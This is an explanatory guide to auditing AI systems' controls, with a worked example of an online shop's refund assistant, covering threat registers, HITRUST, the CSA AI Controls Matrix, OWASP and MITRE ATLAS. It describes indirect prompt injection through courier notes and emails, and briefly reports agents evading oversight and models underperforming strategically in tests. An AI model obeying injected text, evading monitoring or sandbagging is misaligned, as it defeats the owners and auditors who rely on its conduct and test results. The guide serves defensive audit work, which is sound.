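# How audits of AI systems check documented threats against implemented controls

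## What does an audit of an AI system's controls compare?

An audit of an AI system's controls is an independent check of whether the system's owner has foreseen how the system could cause harm and has effectively addressed each possible harm. The auditor compares what the owner claims, or what a law or standard requires, with evidence of how the system runs. This applies whether the owner is a shop whose chatbot answers customers, a bank that screens loan applications with a model, or one of the few companies that train the most capable models.

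The method is older than AI, and most of its vocabulary comes from accountants, who audit the controls that companies place on their bookkeeping, and security specialists, who assess the controls on computer networks. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering evidence and judging how far it meets a set of criteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, similarly defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or a system complies with the relevant standards, policies or procedures.

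### From threat to acceptance

Suppose an online shop lets an AI assistant handle complaints and pay refunds. A threat is a way an attacker, a user, an accident or the AI system itself could cause harm. For example, a customer could falsely claim that a parcel never came, and word the complaint so that the assistant pays. The shop records this threat in its threat model, a document that describes the system, the assumptions behind it, the threats to it and the planned countermeasures. It also keeps a threat register, which lists each threat with the part of the system it affects. Under *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of US companies' financial controls, an auditor may look for sources of error by asking "what could go wrong?", and the same question works for the shop.

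A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a threat. People who work on AI more often call it a "safeguard". The shop's control is a rule in its payment software that holds any refund above €50 until an employee approves it. To test the control, the auditor might request a €60 refund in a copy of the system to see whether the software holds it, and then check whether each past refund above €50 has a recorded approval.

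The rule does nothing about false claims of €50 or less. The risk that remains after a control has taken effect is called the residual risk. If the shop expects thirty such claims a month, averaging €20 each, it stands to lose €600 a month, plus any false claims that an inattentive employee approves. Acceptance is the decision to live with that risk. Someone with the authority to make this decision compares the residual risk with the risk tolerance, which is the stated limit on how much risk the owner accepts. If the limit is €1,000 a month, the shop can carry on as it is, but if the limit is €500, it needs another control, perhaps a cap on refunds per customer. Pillitteri's introduction to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) procedures for assessing security controls likewise ties the procedures to an organisation's stated risk tolerance.

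A thoroughly tested control is of little use if it addresses the wrong threat, and so is a generous tolerance based on a guess about how many customers lie. Auditors therefore like to see how these parts connect in a traceability matrix, a table that links each threat to its controls, each control to its test and each test to its result. The links are seldom one to one. PCAOB points out that, among financial controls, several may address the same risk and one may address several risks, and that the auditor need not test redundant controls unless redundancy is the aim.

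### Criterion, evidence and finding

An auditor compares evidence against a requirement or claim, called the audit criterion. According to ISO, possible sources of criteria include policies, procedures, laws, contracts and industry standards. Evidence means records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criterion and verifiable. The comparison produces a finding of conformity or nonconformity, and the auditor considers all the findings to reach an overall conclusion.

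In the shop, the criterion might be that an employee approves every refund above €50, and the evidence would be the payment log. If the log shows 212 such refunds but only 209 approvals, the finding is a nonconformity, because three refunds were paid without approval. The auditor judges in the conclusion whether three is a lot.

The choice of criterion can decide an audit's result. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in the US criminal justice system to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates, or how often the tool wrongly marked people as likely reoffenders, and found that the rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, which requires a given score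 to correspond to the same rate of reoffending in each group. Both sides used the same data but disagreed about the criterion, so further testing of the tool could not have settled the dispute.

An audit can also miss threats if its only criterion is the owner's own documents. An owner that had written down three threats and dealt with all three would pass, however many others it had overlooked. The same problem arises with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. An auditor can verify every claim in it and still miss what its writers left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for auditors of leading AI developers to verify the company's claims and also to evaluate its systems and practices against its stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

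### Design and operation

A control can fail in its design or in its operation. Design effectiveness is whether the control would counter the threat if it worked as described. Operating effectiveness is whether it did work as described throughout the period audited. Suppose the shop's assistant can split a €120 refund into three payments of €40. The approval rule then fails in design, because the money can leave without approval even when the software follows the rule exactly. If the assistant cannot split payments, the design is sound, but the rule still fails in operation if the employee approves every request unread or if an update switched the rule off for two weeks in May.

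The PCAOB requires auditors to test both the design and the operation of a control, including whether the people who run it have the authority and competence to do so. Auditors can judge the design only if someone has stated what the control is for. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA, 2019) calls this purpose the "control objective" and ties it to the risks that the control is meant to reduce. If nobody can connect a rule to a threat, the rule has no objective in this sense, and an auditor cannot call it effective or ineffective.

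Under NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), an assessor determines whether an organisation has implemented its controls correctly, whether they operate as intended and whether they produce the desired outcome. NIST warns against treating the assessment as a checklist or as paperwork for passing an inspection. The 2017 breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax, cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), shows the danger of relying on documents. Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies that an auditor reading only the documents would have found in order, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

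The PCAOB allows that a control may be effective even if it sometimes deviates from its description, because controls cannot give absolute assurance. The three unapproved refunds therefore do not by themselves show that the shop's rule is ineffective. The auditor has to find out why they happened and what they could have cost.

### What evaluations, attacks and certificates contribute

In everyday speech, people also call several other activities audits. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the general term and divide it into evaluation, which measures or characterises the properties of a system or the organisation that runs it, and verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit may involve either.

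A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find security holes in software. It doesn't need a requirement to compare the result with, so a model that solves 62% of a set of tasks has neither passed nor failed until someone sets a required score. Auditors can use such an evaluation mainly to learn about threats. If a model cannot write a working attack program but its successor can, the threat of such attacks goes from remote to urgent, and the threat register should reflect that change.

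Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make the system fail, as an adversary would. Penetration testing is an older practice from computer security, in which hired specialists try to break into networks, accounts and servers with the owner's permission. At the shop, a red team would write deceptive complaints to the assistant, while penetration testers would attack the server it runs on. Both supply evidence about controls, and both can reveal threats missing from the register. One successful attack proves that a control can fail, but a week of failed attempts proves only that those attackers did not get through in that time. Neither exercise covers the rest of the chain. Red teamers, for example, do not normally ask who accepted the remaining risk.

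Certification is a statement, usually by an outside body, that an organisation or product meets a published standard. It is based on an audit, and a later auditor can use the certificate as evidence, but only for what it covers. Leading AI developers publish security certifications such as ISO certificates and SOC 2, a report on a service company's controls. Gomez and colleagues accept that these strengthen confidence in particular technical claims, but find little evidence that outside assurance yet extends to the companies' governance or to their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The shop's auditor could not use an information security certificate to judge whether the assistant pays out on false complaints.

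Audits also differ by who performs them. Internal auditors are the owner's employees or, sometimes, outside contractors, and they report directly to its board. External auditors come from a customer checking on its supplier or from an independent firm. In a regulatory inspection, a public authority uses its legal powers to examine the organisation, often on the premises, as in nuclear power, banking and meat production (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Vadlamani and colleagues observe that internal teams can usually examine the inside of a model and how the company trained it, while independent auditors see part of this and outside researchers often see only the model's inputs and outputs. The auditors' level of access affects the assurance level, a grade for how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

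### The model and the system around it

An AI model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, for example a complaint into a reply. The AI system is the model plus everything that determines what effect its output has: the instructions the owner adds to each request, the data and tools the model can use, its permissions, the filters and logs, and the staff who oversee it. The shop rents its model from a supplier. The shop's approval rule is in the payment software, outside the model, so it would hold back a €60 refund whichever model proposed it.

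Testing the model and drawing conclusions about the system causes much confusion. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge the risk of a whole system from one part. This error can make the risk look lower or higher than it is. Even if a model refuses nearly every harmful request, the system around it may be risky because nobody reads its alarms. A model with poor refusals may do little damage if it has no tools and no access to anything valuable.

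Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of the model, the surrounding system and governance, each of which misses something. Auditing the model shows its dangerous abilities most directly, but does nothing to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Auditing the surrounding system can establish whether staff would notice and contain a successful jailbreak, an input that gets round the model's safeguards, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. A governance audit checks that the right people make decisions with the right information, but a company can pass one while its technical controls are failing, as Equifax might have done.

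Outsiders have mostly tested the most capable models through an API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model. Charnock and colleagues object that this reveals little about how a developer monitors and restricts the AI it uses internally. They propose giving independent evaluators roughly the same access to live systems, staff and documents that employees have.

### What AI changes

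The payment rule either stops a €60 refund or it does not. A refusal that the supplier has trained into the model can block a complaint on one attempt and let the same complaint through on the next, because a language model usually draws each piece of its answer at random from a range of likely continuations. The auditor therefore needs to make enough attempts to estimate how often the refusal fails. If it fails in 2% of attempts, an auditor who tries ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing no failure (0.98^10).

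The design of a trained safeguard is also harder to judge. Anyone can read the €50 rule and see that three smaller payments would get around it. Machine learning, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, produces models that learn from data without explicit programming, so no line of code corresponds to a refusal. Some capabilities also emerge unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up. An auditor therefore has to rely largely on experiments to judge whether a trained safeguard would counter a threat, which makes the accountants' distinction between design and operation less clear.

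The supplier can also adjust or replace the model behind the shop's assistant, which leaves the shop with test results for a model it no longer uses. Brundage and colleagues write that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They also hold that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if that model or system has been audited too. A shop would find this condition hard to meet, because it can ask its supplier for an audit report but can hardly commission one. Even an unchanged model may behave differently than it did in testing because, as Vadlamani and colleagues point out, the incoming data shift, users adapt to the system's outputs and new uses appear after release.

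The least familiar change is that the system itself can be a source of threats. Audits of financial controls look for error and fraud by people. An AI agent, a system that pursues goals with tools and little or no human oversight, can take a harmful step that no one requested. The shop's assistant, set up to close complaints quickly, might pay refunds that customers never claimed because payment closes the case. More seriously, Charnock and colleagues report that weak monitoring and containment at AI developers have let agents evade oversight and reach external computer systems. Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable models will be more likely to underperform strategically. A model that did so in a test would also make the audit's evidence unreliable. A threat register that lists only thieves, careless staff and dishonest customers is therefore incomplete for any system that can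 act on its own.

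## Are the documented threats complete and up to date?

Auditors read the threat documentation before they look at any control. An auditor who starts with the controls soon sees the system as its owner does, as a set of solved problems, and is unlikely to notice a problem nobody thought of. The auditor checks whether the owner keeps the documentation current, whether it omits threats that a competent person would have found, and whether it describes the system that is running.

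### HITRUST's threat register

HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' information security, requires in its *AI Security Assessment and Certification Specification* that a company deploying an AI system keep a register of AI-specific security threats. The company must identify these threats before it deploys a new model, at least every six months after that, and whenever a security incident involving the system occurs. For each threat, the register must include at least a description and the component affected, such as the training data, the model or an API.

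With only two required fields, the shop could write "customer gets the assistant to pay a false claim; component: assistant" and meet the minimum without recording how likely this is or what it would cost. HITRUST covers those matters in a companion requirement on threat modelling, under which the company evaluates its exposure to each threat and decides whether it needs more countermeasures. The component field is still useful because an auditor can sort the register by component and see which parts of the system have no threats listed.

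To check the triggers, the auditor mostly compares dates. Suppose the shop revised its register on 20 February and 28 June, and switched to a new model on 14 June. The revisions are well under six months apart, but the shop deployed the model two weeks before it looked for new threats, which is a nonconformity. The auditor should take the deployment date from the software's change log, since a team that forgot to revise the register may also have forgotten to record the new model in it. The shop also cannot rely on its supplier's register. HITRUST lets companies inherit some requirements from a certified supplier, but it makes the application owner and the model supplier each responsible for meeting this one.

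To check whether the company has implemented the requirement, HITRUST suggests that the assessor select a sample from the threat register and confirm that the company has identified and documented all AI-specific threats. The assessor also confirms that the entries have both fields and that the company reviewed the register on schedule. A sample drawn from the register can show that the company described its recorded threats properly, but it can't reveal a threat that the company never recorded. Accountants looking for unrecorded debts avoid this problem by starting with suppliers' invoices and checking whether they appear in the books.

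HITRUST's example measure, the percentage of a company's AI threats that it has correctly documented in the register, has the same difficulty. If the shop has correctly documented 18 threats and overlooked 6, the true figure is 75%, but the shop will report 100% because it doesn't know about the 6. HITRUST's example test for threat modelling is better because the assessor starts with a sample of security incidents and newly identified threats, then checks whether the company did any threat modelling in response.

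An assessor who finds the register poor may still recommend certification. HITRUST doesn't require a company to fully implement all of its AI security requirements. A company needs an average score of at least 62 in each domain to earn the r2 certificate (HITRUST, 2024), so good scores elsewhere in risk management can make up for a bad register.

### Control TVM-04 in the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). Control TVM-04, on threat analysis, requires the owner to define, implement and evaluate processes for identifying and assessing threats to its cloud and AI systems, and to build threat models according to industry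 best practice.

For companies that develop and train models, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) breaks the audit of TVM-04 into six steps. The auditor verifies that the company has processes for identifying threats and for assessing them, that these processes comply with regulations and best practice, that the company monitors them with metrics, and that someone reviews them periodically. The remaining step is to check that the company defines countermeasures promptly, prioritises them and applies them, but it covers only threats the company has already identified.

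An auditor could complete all six steps without judging whether any threat was missing. TVM-04 is also harder to fail than HITRUST's requirement because it prescribes no minimum fields and doesn't define "periodically", whereas a HITRUST register that has gone seven months without a review is plainly late. But TVM-04 covers a broader range of threats. HITRUST's requirement is limited to AI-specific security threats, which arguably don't include a customer who simply lies about a parcel. A register could therefore omit the threat that costs the shop most and still satisfy HITRUST's assessor.

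Other controls in the matrix have the auditor check what the threat models cover. Under AIS-01 the auditor checks whether they include misuse of the system's interfaces, and under TVM-10 whether the company has modelled threats to the training pipeline. The best idea is in AIS-04, where the auditor obtains an inventory of every model the company developed or modified in the period, cross-checks it against training logs and deployment records, and asks to see the threat models for a sample. A model that the company left off its inventory will show up in the logs. The Secure Controls Framework, another catalogue of controls, requires threat modelling for AI to cover attack surfaces, adversarial threats and misuse scenarios, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Secure Controls Framework*.

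This attention to process makes sense because two auditors will agree on whether a review took place in March, though they may disagree on whether it was any good. But a company can hold its review on schedule every six months and approve the same incomplete list of threats each time, so somebody has to examine the content as well.

### Comparing the register with public catalogues

The quickest way to find missing threats is to compare the register with published lists. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems arranged by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve) and technique (how). OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks to applications built on large language models, and a separate list for agents. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's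 goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which they occur. HITRUST consulted the 2023 edition for its requirements, and NIST issued a revised edition in 2025.

The edition of MITRE's ATLAS catalogue matters because the catalogue grows quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 and 56 for November, an increase of 28 entries in about two months. EC-Council, a training company, gives a later count of 170 techniques, which may include sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, so a company that reviews its register every six months, as HITRUST allows, can be up to six editions behind by the next review.

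OWASP (2026) released the current list for language model applications in August 2026 and mapped its entries to ATLAS, NIST's work and its own list for agents. An auditor can thus start with ten headings and follow them to the details. In order, as SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports them, the ten are:

1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
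3. excessive agency
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses
10. improper output handling

For each entry, the auditor notes whether the owner included it in the register, left it out with a reason, or left it out without one. Only an unexplained omission is a finding. The shop doesn't train models, so it can reasonably write that poisoned training data is a threat to its supplier and reaches the shop only through the supply chain. It has less reason to omit unbounded consumption, in which someone floods the assistant with requests, because the shop pays its supplier for every request.

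The absence of past incidents is a poor reason to leave a threat out of the register. Prompt injection, in which input changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, tops OWASP's list because practitioners judge it to be the biggest risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains that it would not make the top ten on the number of recorded incidents alone. OWASP says that companies work hard to prevent these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible, but practitioners would say the same if they had overrated the threat. The auditor doesn't need to settle the question, because adding a threat to the register takes little effort, and if it is missing, nobody may test the defence against it.

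Standards that refer to these catalogues tend to lag behind them. Version 11.8.0 of the HITRUST framework added a mapping to OWASP's 2025 list, which OWASP has now replaced. Teams can also work through ATLAS as mechanically as any other list, although Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends it as a shared vocabulary for threat modelling, on the grounds that teams without one overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

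### Walking through the system

No catalogue will list the fact that the shop's assistant can split a €120 refund into three, because that threat depends on how this particular system is put together. To find such threats, the auditor gets the architecture diagram and follows one complaint from start to finish with an engineer.

The customer's message goes to the assistant, which looks up the order in a database, fetches the parcel's status from the courier's website, requests a refund through the payment software, emails the customer and writes a log entry. Wherever data pass from one party or program to another, the auditor asks what could go wrong and checks whether the register covers it. If the courier's status page includes a free-text delivery note, for example, anyone who can write the note can include instructions that the model will read. The shop's register lists prompt injection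 but names only the chat window as the affected component, so anyone who relies on the register will test only the chat window.

A table listing each component and its number of registered threats helps reveal gaps. If the shop has seven components and two have no registered threats, that may be correct, but the owner should be able to explain why. It also helps to build the list of components from something other than the diagram, such as the network configuration, the access keys in use or the invoices from software suppliers, because engineers often draw the diagram when they design a system and may not update it.

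### Tracing incidents and red-team findings

Past incidents are the least speculative evidence of missing threats. The auditor collects a year of incident reports, customer complaints and support tickets, and tries to match each to an entry in the register. Suppose the shop had 14 incidents involving the assistant and 11 match an entry. In two of the other three, the assistant quoted an out-of-date returns policy, and in the third it sent one customer's address to another. The register therefore lacks at least two threats. The shop also missed one of HITRUST's triggers for reviewing the threats, because the leaked address was a security incident.

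Auditors also need to check that red-team findings are in the threat register. HITRUST requires security assessments, such as red teaming, before a company deploys a new model or significantly changes the supporting infrastructure, and at least once a year. It also requires the company to act on the results. Often, however, an engineer fixes the weakness and closes the ticket without adding it to the register. If a new model brings the weakness back, the register has no entry to prompt a test for it. Reports by outsiders are particularly useful for this check because outsiders don't share the owner's assumptions about what could happen. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists.

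Auditors can also use incidents at other organisations to check whether a company's threat register is complete. MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, by mapping patterns of behaviour to techniques in ATLAS and identifying the techniques attackers depend on. If a company runs a similar agent but its register lists none of these techniques, it should explain why.

### Checking the assumptions

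A threat model is only valid for the system it describes. Its authors assume certain users, tools, permissions and network connections, and they leave out whatever those assumptions make impossible. The auditor therefore compares each assumption with the deployed system. For the shop, the results might look like this:

| | The threat model assumes | The auditor examines | The running system |
|---|---|---|---|
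| Users | Customers logged in to an account | Login settings and access logs | Guests can use the assistant too |
| Tools | Order lookup and refunds | The list of tools the software offers the model | The assistant can also change delivery addresses |
| Permissions | Access to the current customer's orders | The assistant's database rights | It can read and alter every order |
| Network | The shop's servers and the courier's website | Firewall rules and a trial connection | It can reach any website |

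All of the shop's controls, including the approval rule for refunds, might still work when a guest asks the assistant to redirect someone else's €400 parcel to a new address. The assistant redirects it, and the rule doesn't apply because no refund takes place. The documented threats no longer cover everything that can go wrong, but an auditor who tested only the controls would have given the shop a clean report.

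Many assumptions are unwritten, so the auditor has to infer them from the entries. If the shop rates prompt injection as unlikely, the auditor asks what would have to be true for that rating to be right. The shop may be assuming that only customers can send text to the assistant, which the courier's delivery note has already disproved. The auditor should test assumptions about isolation, for example by trying to reach an outside address from within the system, because the diagram shows only the intended design. In 2026, several leading AI developers learned that environments they had assumed to be isolated were not.

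HITRUST requires the company to look for threats again when there is a new model, but neither its register requirement nor its threat modelling requirement lists a new tool or a wider permission as a trigger. If the shop enabled address changes the day after a review, it could run the assistant for nearly six months before it had to reassess the threats. HITRUST does require change control over the tools that language models use, so the auditor can compare the dates in those records with the register. A sensible owner would make any change to users, tools, permissions or network access a trigger too.

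When the threat model's assumptions don't match the actual system, the auditor can ask the owner to revise the threat model before continuing, or can continue and limit the conclusion to the system as documented. The second option is quicker, but its conclusion is of little value to anyone who uses the actual system.

### Threats from the model's own behaviour

ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy are both catalogues of attacks, so their entries all involve an attacker. A threat register copied from them will omit damage that a model does without being attacked. OWASP's list also includes excessive agency, which covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs, and only the manipulated ones require an adversary. Practitioners moved this risk from sixth place to third in 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine lists its main causes as too many functions, too many permissions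 and too much autonomy. Four of the 13 threats that HITRUST considers are grouped under language models themselves: confabulation (confidently stated falsehoods), excessive agency, the disclosure of sensitive information and the generation of harmful code.

Governments have begun to issue separate guidance on AI agents. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published its guidance in May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The American Hospital Association's *Agencies issue guidance on adopting agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the guidance covers risks arising from a system's behaviour as well as threats and vulnerabilities within it.

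To check a register for such threats, the auditor can go through the tools one at a time and ask what would happen if the model used each one without being asked, on the wrong customer, or repeatedly. If the shop's assistant got into a loop and refunded the same customer €45 thirty times, the shop would lose €1,350 without any refund reaching the €50 threshold. That threat belongs in the register whether the cause is a software fault, a badly worded instruction or an odd goal the model picked up in training.

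Developers of the most capable models need more entries in their threat documentation, including for models that evade monitoring or deliberately underperform in tests. They can't dismiss these threats just because they sell the model as a chatbot. For control AIS-11 of its AI Controls Matrix, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors determine from the documentation whether a model supports agent-like behaviour, such as planning actions or calling other software, that someone could later build into an agent.

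### Threats that nobody has listed

ATLAS gives each technique a maturity level based on the evidence for its use. One level, "feasible", means that someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. A catalogue built on such evidence cannot include attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so the registers that companies copy from it omit them too.

An auditor can roughly estimate how many threats are missing with a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose the auditor lists 20 threats to the shop before opening its register. The register has 24, and 15 appear in both. If the two lists are independent and every threat is equally easy to find, the total is about 24 × 20 / 15 = 32. Together the lists contain 29 different threats, so about 3 are missing from both.

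The lists are hardly ever independent. If 10 of the 15 shared threats are there only because both parties read OWASP's list, those 10 should be set aside, which leaves 14 threats in the register, 10 on the auditor's list and 5 on both. The estimated total is then 14 × 10 / 5 = 28, or 38 with the OWASP ten added back, and the estimated number of undiscovered threats rises from 3 to 9. Even that is probably too low, since a threat that one expert finds hard to imagine is usually hard for others to imagine too. The calculation is best used as a warning, because a large overlap between two lists may only mean that the people who wrote them read the same things.

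In guidance quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*, CISA and its partners advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. OWASP's advice on prompt injection is similarly to design the surrounding system on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model can do. An auditor can apply this to the register by looking for an entry that specifies a harm but leaves the cause open, such as "the assistant pays out large sums for a reason we did not foresee". A daily limit of €500 on the assistant's total refunds would address that entry and also limit losses from the lying customer, the split payment and the loop.

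## Does every documented threat have a control in place?

A company can describe a threat well, review it every six months and still do nothing about it. Once auditors have accepted the threat register, they check whether the company has assigned a control to each threat and whether that control covers the right part of the system. They later test whether the control works.

### Reading the matrix in both directions

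The traceability matrix makes this check fairly mechanical. The auditor looks for threats with no control listed beside them. Each one is a finding unless the owner has accepted the risk or another company is responsible for the control. If the owner has accepted the risk, the auditor asks who made that decision and when.

The auditor tries to match each control to a documented threat. A control with no match may be left over from an older version of the system and now waste money. It may also address a real threat that nobody documented.

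For this second reading, the auditor has to list the controls from the system itself: the rules in the payment software, the filter settings, the access rights and the approval steps in staff procedures. The list can't come from the matrix, where most controls already have a threat beside them. If the company has no matrix, only a register in one file and a list of controls in another, the auditor builds one with the engineers and asks them to explain each link, because a link that nobody can explain is probably a guess.

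### A customer-service agent

The shop now connects its assistant, which still runs on a supplier's model, to the customer-service inbox. The assistant reads emails as well as chat messages, looks up orders and issues refunds. This arrangement is ordinary, and Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* includes a scenario in which a small retailer's chatbot tracks orders using an outside provider's model. The UK government commissioned the guide to help organisations follow its voluntary code, but the guide leaves standards bodies and the assurance industry to decide how to verify compliance.

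Five of the threats in the shop's register concern the new arrangement. One of them involves the system prompt, the standing instructions that the shop adds to every request. The auditor's matrix looks like this, without the columns for each control's test and result, which are still empty:

| Threat | Control | On chat | On email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in an email trigger a refund | Filter that looks for instructions in incoming messages | Yes | No |
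| | Employee approves refunds above €50 | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant discloses another customer's data | Order lookup returns only the current customer's orders | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker compromises a third-party component | Shop installs only versions it has checked | Yes | Yes |
| A supplier's model update changes the assistant's behaviour | None | – | – |
| An employee alters the system prompt | Second employee approves every change | Yes | Yes |
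| None in the register | Text message to the customer when a delivery address changes | Yes | Yes |

The auditor writes up three findings:

1. The shop has no control for a model update that changes the assistant's behaviour. The threat has been in the register since February, but nobody has assigned a control to it or recorded a decision to accept the risk. The engineers relied on the supplier to test its updates. The supplier does so, but without the shop's system prompt or refund software. If an update made the assistant more generous, the shop would learn of it from the monthly accounts. The shop should run a fixed set of test complaints on each new version before switching to it, and keep the old version available where the supplier allows this.

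2. The message filter does not run on email. The shop's own records list it as a control against instructions hidden in emails, but the configuration shows that the engineers connected it only to the chat window and did not extend it when they added the inbox. The approval rule still holds back refunds above €50. An attacker who sends forty emails and obtains €45 with each would get €1,800. The shop should connect the filter to the inbox, and until then it should stop the assistant from issuing refunds by email.

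3. The software texts customers when someone changes a delivery address, but no threat in the register explains why. An engineer added the message after a parcel went to a stranger. The control is useful, and the fault lies in the register. Without an entry, nobody has to check that the texts go out, and a manager who wants to save on text messages could switch them off. The shop should add the threat and consider whether a text is enough, since it reaches the customer only after the change.

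The missing email filter is the most urgent gap, because anyone who can send an email can exploit it today. It is also the easiest to overlook, because its row has two controls and would pass a check that only looked for at least one per threat.

An auditor needs a criterion for each finding, and the AI Controls Matrix supplies two. For the model update, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells the auditor to check for a process to review suppliers' changes, such as new model versions, and for a way to return to the previous version. For the filter, Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors of application builders to verify the technical measures for validating input as well as the written process. For the unexplained text message, the criterion can be the shop's own policy, if that policy requires a purpose for every control.

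### Choosing the controls

HITRUST, MITRE and ISO each have a method of linking threats to controls, and they start from different ends.

HITRUST's threat-modelling requirement, subtitled "What are we doing about it?", tells the company to identify the countermeasures it already has against threats to its own system. The company must also identify any further countermeasures it needs, given its risk tolerance and the system's risk category. It must do this whenever it identifies a new threat and each time it has to review the register. The assessor can therefore match each new line in the register to a dated piece of threat modelling. The assessor also samples the threat modelling to confirm that it covers exposure, existing countermeasures and further ones.

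The wording requires the company to identify further countermeasures, and a plan could arguably satisfy that requirement. If the shop had written "test new model versions, start in November" beside the fourth threat, its document would have been better, but the shop would have been just as exposed. An auditor should not list planned controls in the column for existing ones.

HITRUST also has its own AI security requirements, which it selects by asking up to three questions rather than by using the company's register. The questions cover the type of model, whether confidential data went into the model or its prompts, and whether the model itself is confidential. The answers add 27 requirements for a rule-based system and between 41 and 44 for a generative one. Two companies with the same kind of assistant but very different threats could therefore get the same list, so the differences have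 to be identified through threat modelling.

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework published by MITRE, links the attacks in ATLAS to SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue of controls that US federal agencies use. For each of 40 threats, a table lists relevant controls under four parts of the system: the environment (such as servers and networks), the AI platform (the software), the model and the data. Another column describes the residual risk.

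The technical name for the shop's hidden instructions is indirect prompt injection. The table lists six controls against it: least privilege, log review, restrictions on who may make changes, protection against malicious code, system monitoring and input validation. All six are in the platform column, and the other three columns are blank. Kressel and colleagues require a company to address a risk in at least one part of the system, so the blank columns are not a gap. They add that the controls offer only limited protection, since a malicious prompt may come from any data source the company doesn't control.

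All five of the shop's threats have a matching row, but a company could still misuse the table, as the row on unvetted model changes shows. Its description calls change management critically important and suggests continual testing, because the effect of a revised model may not be obvious at once. However, the control columns list only supply-chain controls, such as agreements that the supplier will give notice, and refer the reader to other rows for change management. A shop that copied only the control numbers might be notified of every update without testing any of them.

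The framework selects 100 controls. Fifteen of them, including data sanitisation, are not in any of NIST's baselines for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems. An agency could therefore meet the strictest baseline and still lack controls that its AI system needs.

MITRE produced the framework partly because NIST had not adapted its catalogue to AI by April 2025. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting it through five overlays, one each for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. A proposal is a weak audit criterion, so an auditor who wants to use an overlay should first check whether NIST has finalized it.

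ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, adds a check against a list of controls. The company uses its risk assessment to decide which controls it needs, then compares them with the 38 in the standard's Annex A to see whether it has missed any. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The shop might exclude the control on data preparation because it trains no models, but it could hardly exclude the one on suppliers.

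A statement of applicability helps an auditor find controls without a purpose, because the company has to justify each one. But the statement lists controls, so a threat that has none, such as the neglected model update, would not appear in it. To find such threats, the auditor needs to read the statement alongside the risk assessment and the risk treatment plan.

### Shared and inherited controls

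The shop operates only part of its system. For each of the five threats, the model supplier, the cloud host or both hold part of the answer:

| Threat | Model supplier | Cloud host | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Trains the model to resist them | – | Filters messages and limits refunds |
| Another customer's data | Keeps its clients' requests apart | Isolates the shop's database | Restricts the order lookup |
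| Compromised component | Checks the software that serves the model | Updates the servers | Checks the components it installs |
| Model update | Gives notice and keeps the old version for a time | – | Tests the new version |
| Altered system prompt | – | Logs access to the shop's account | Requires a second approval |

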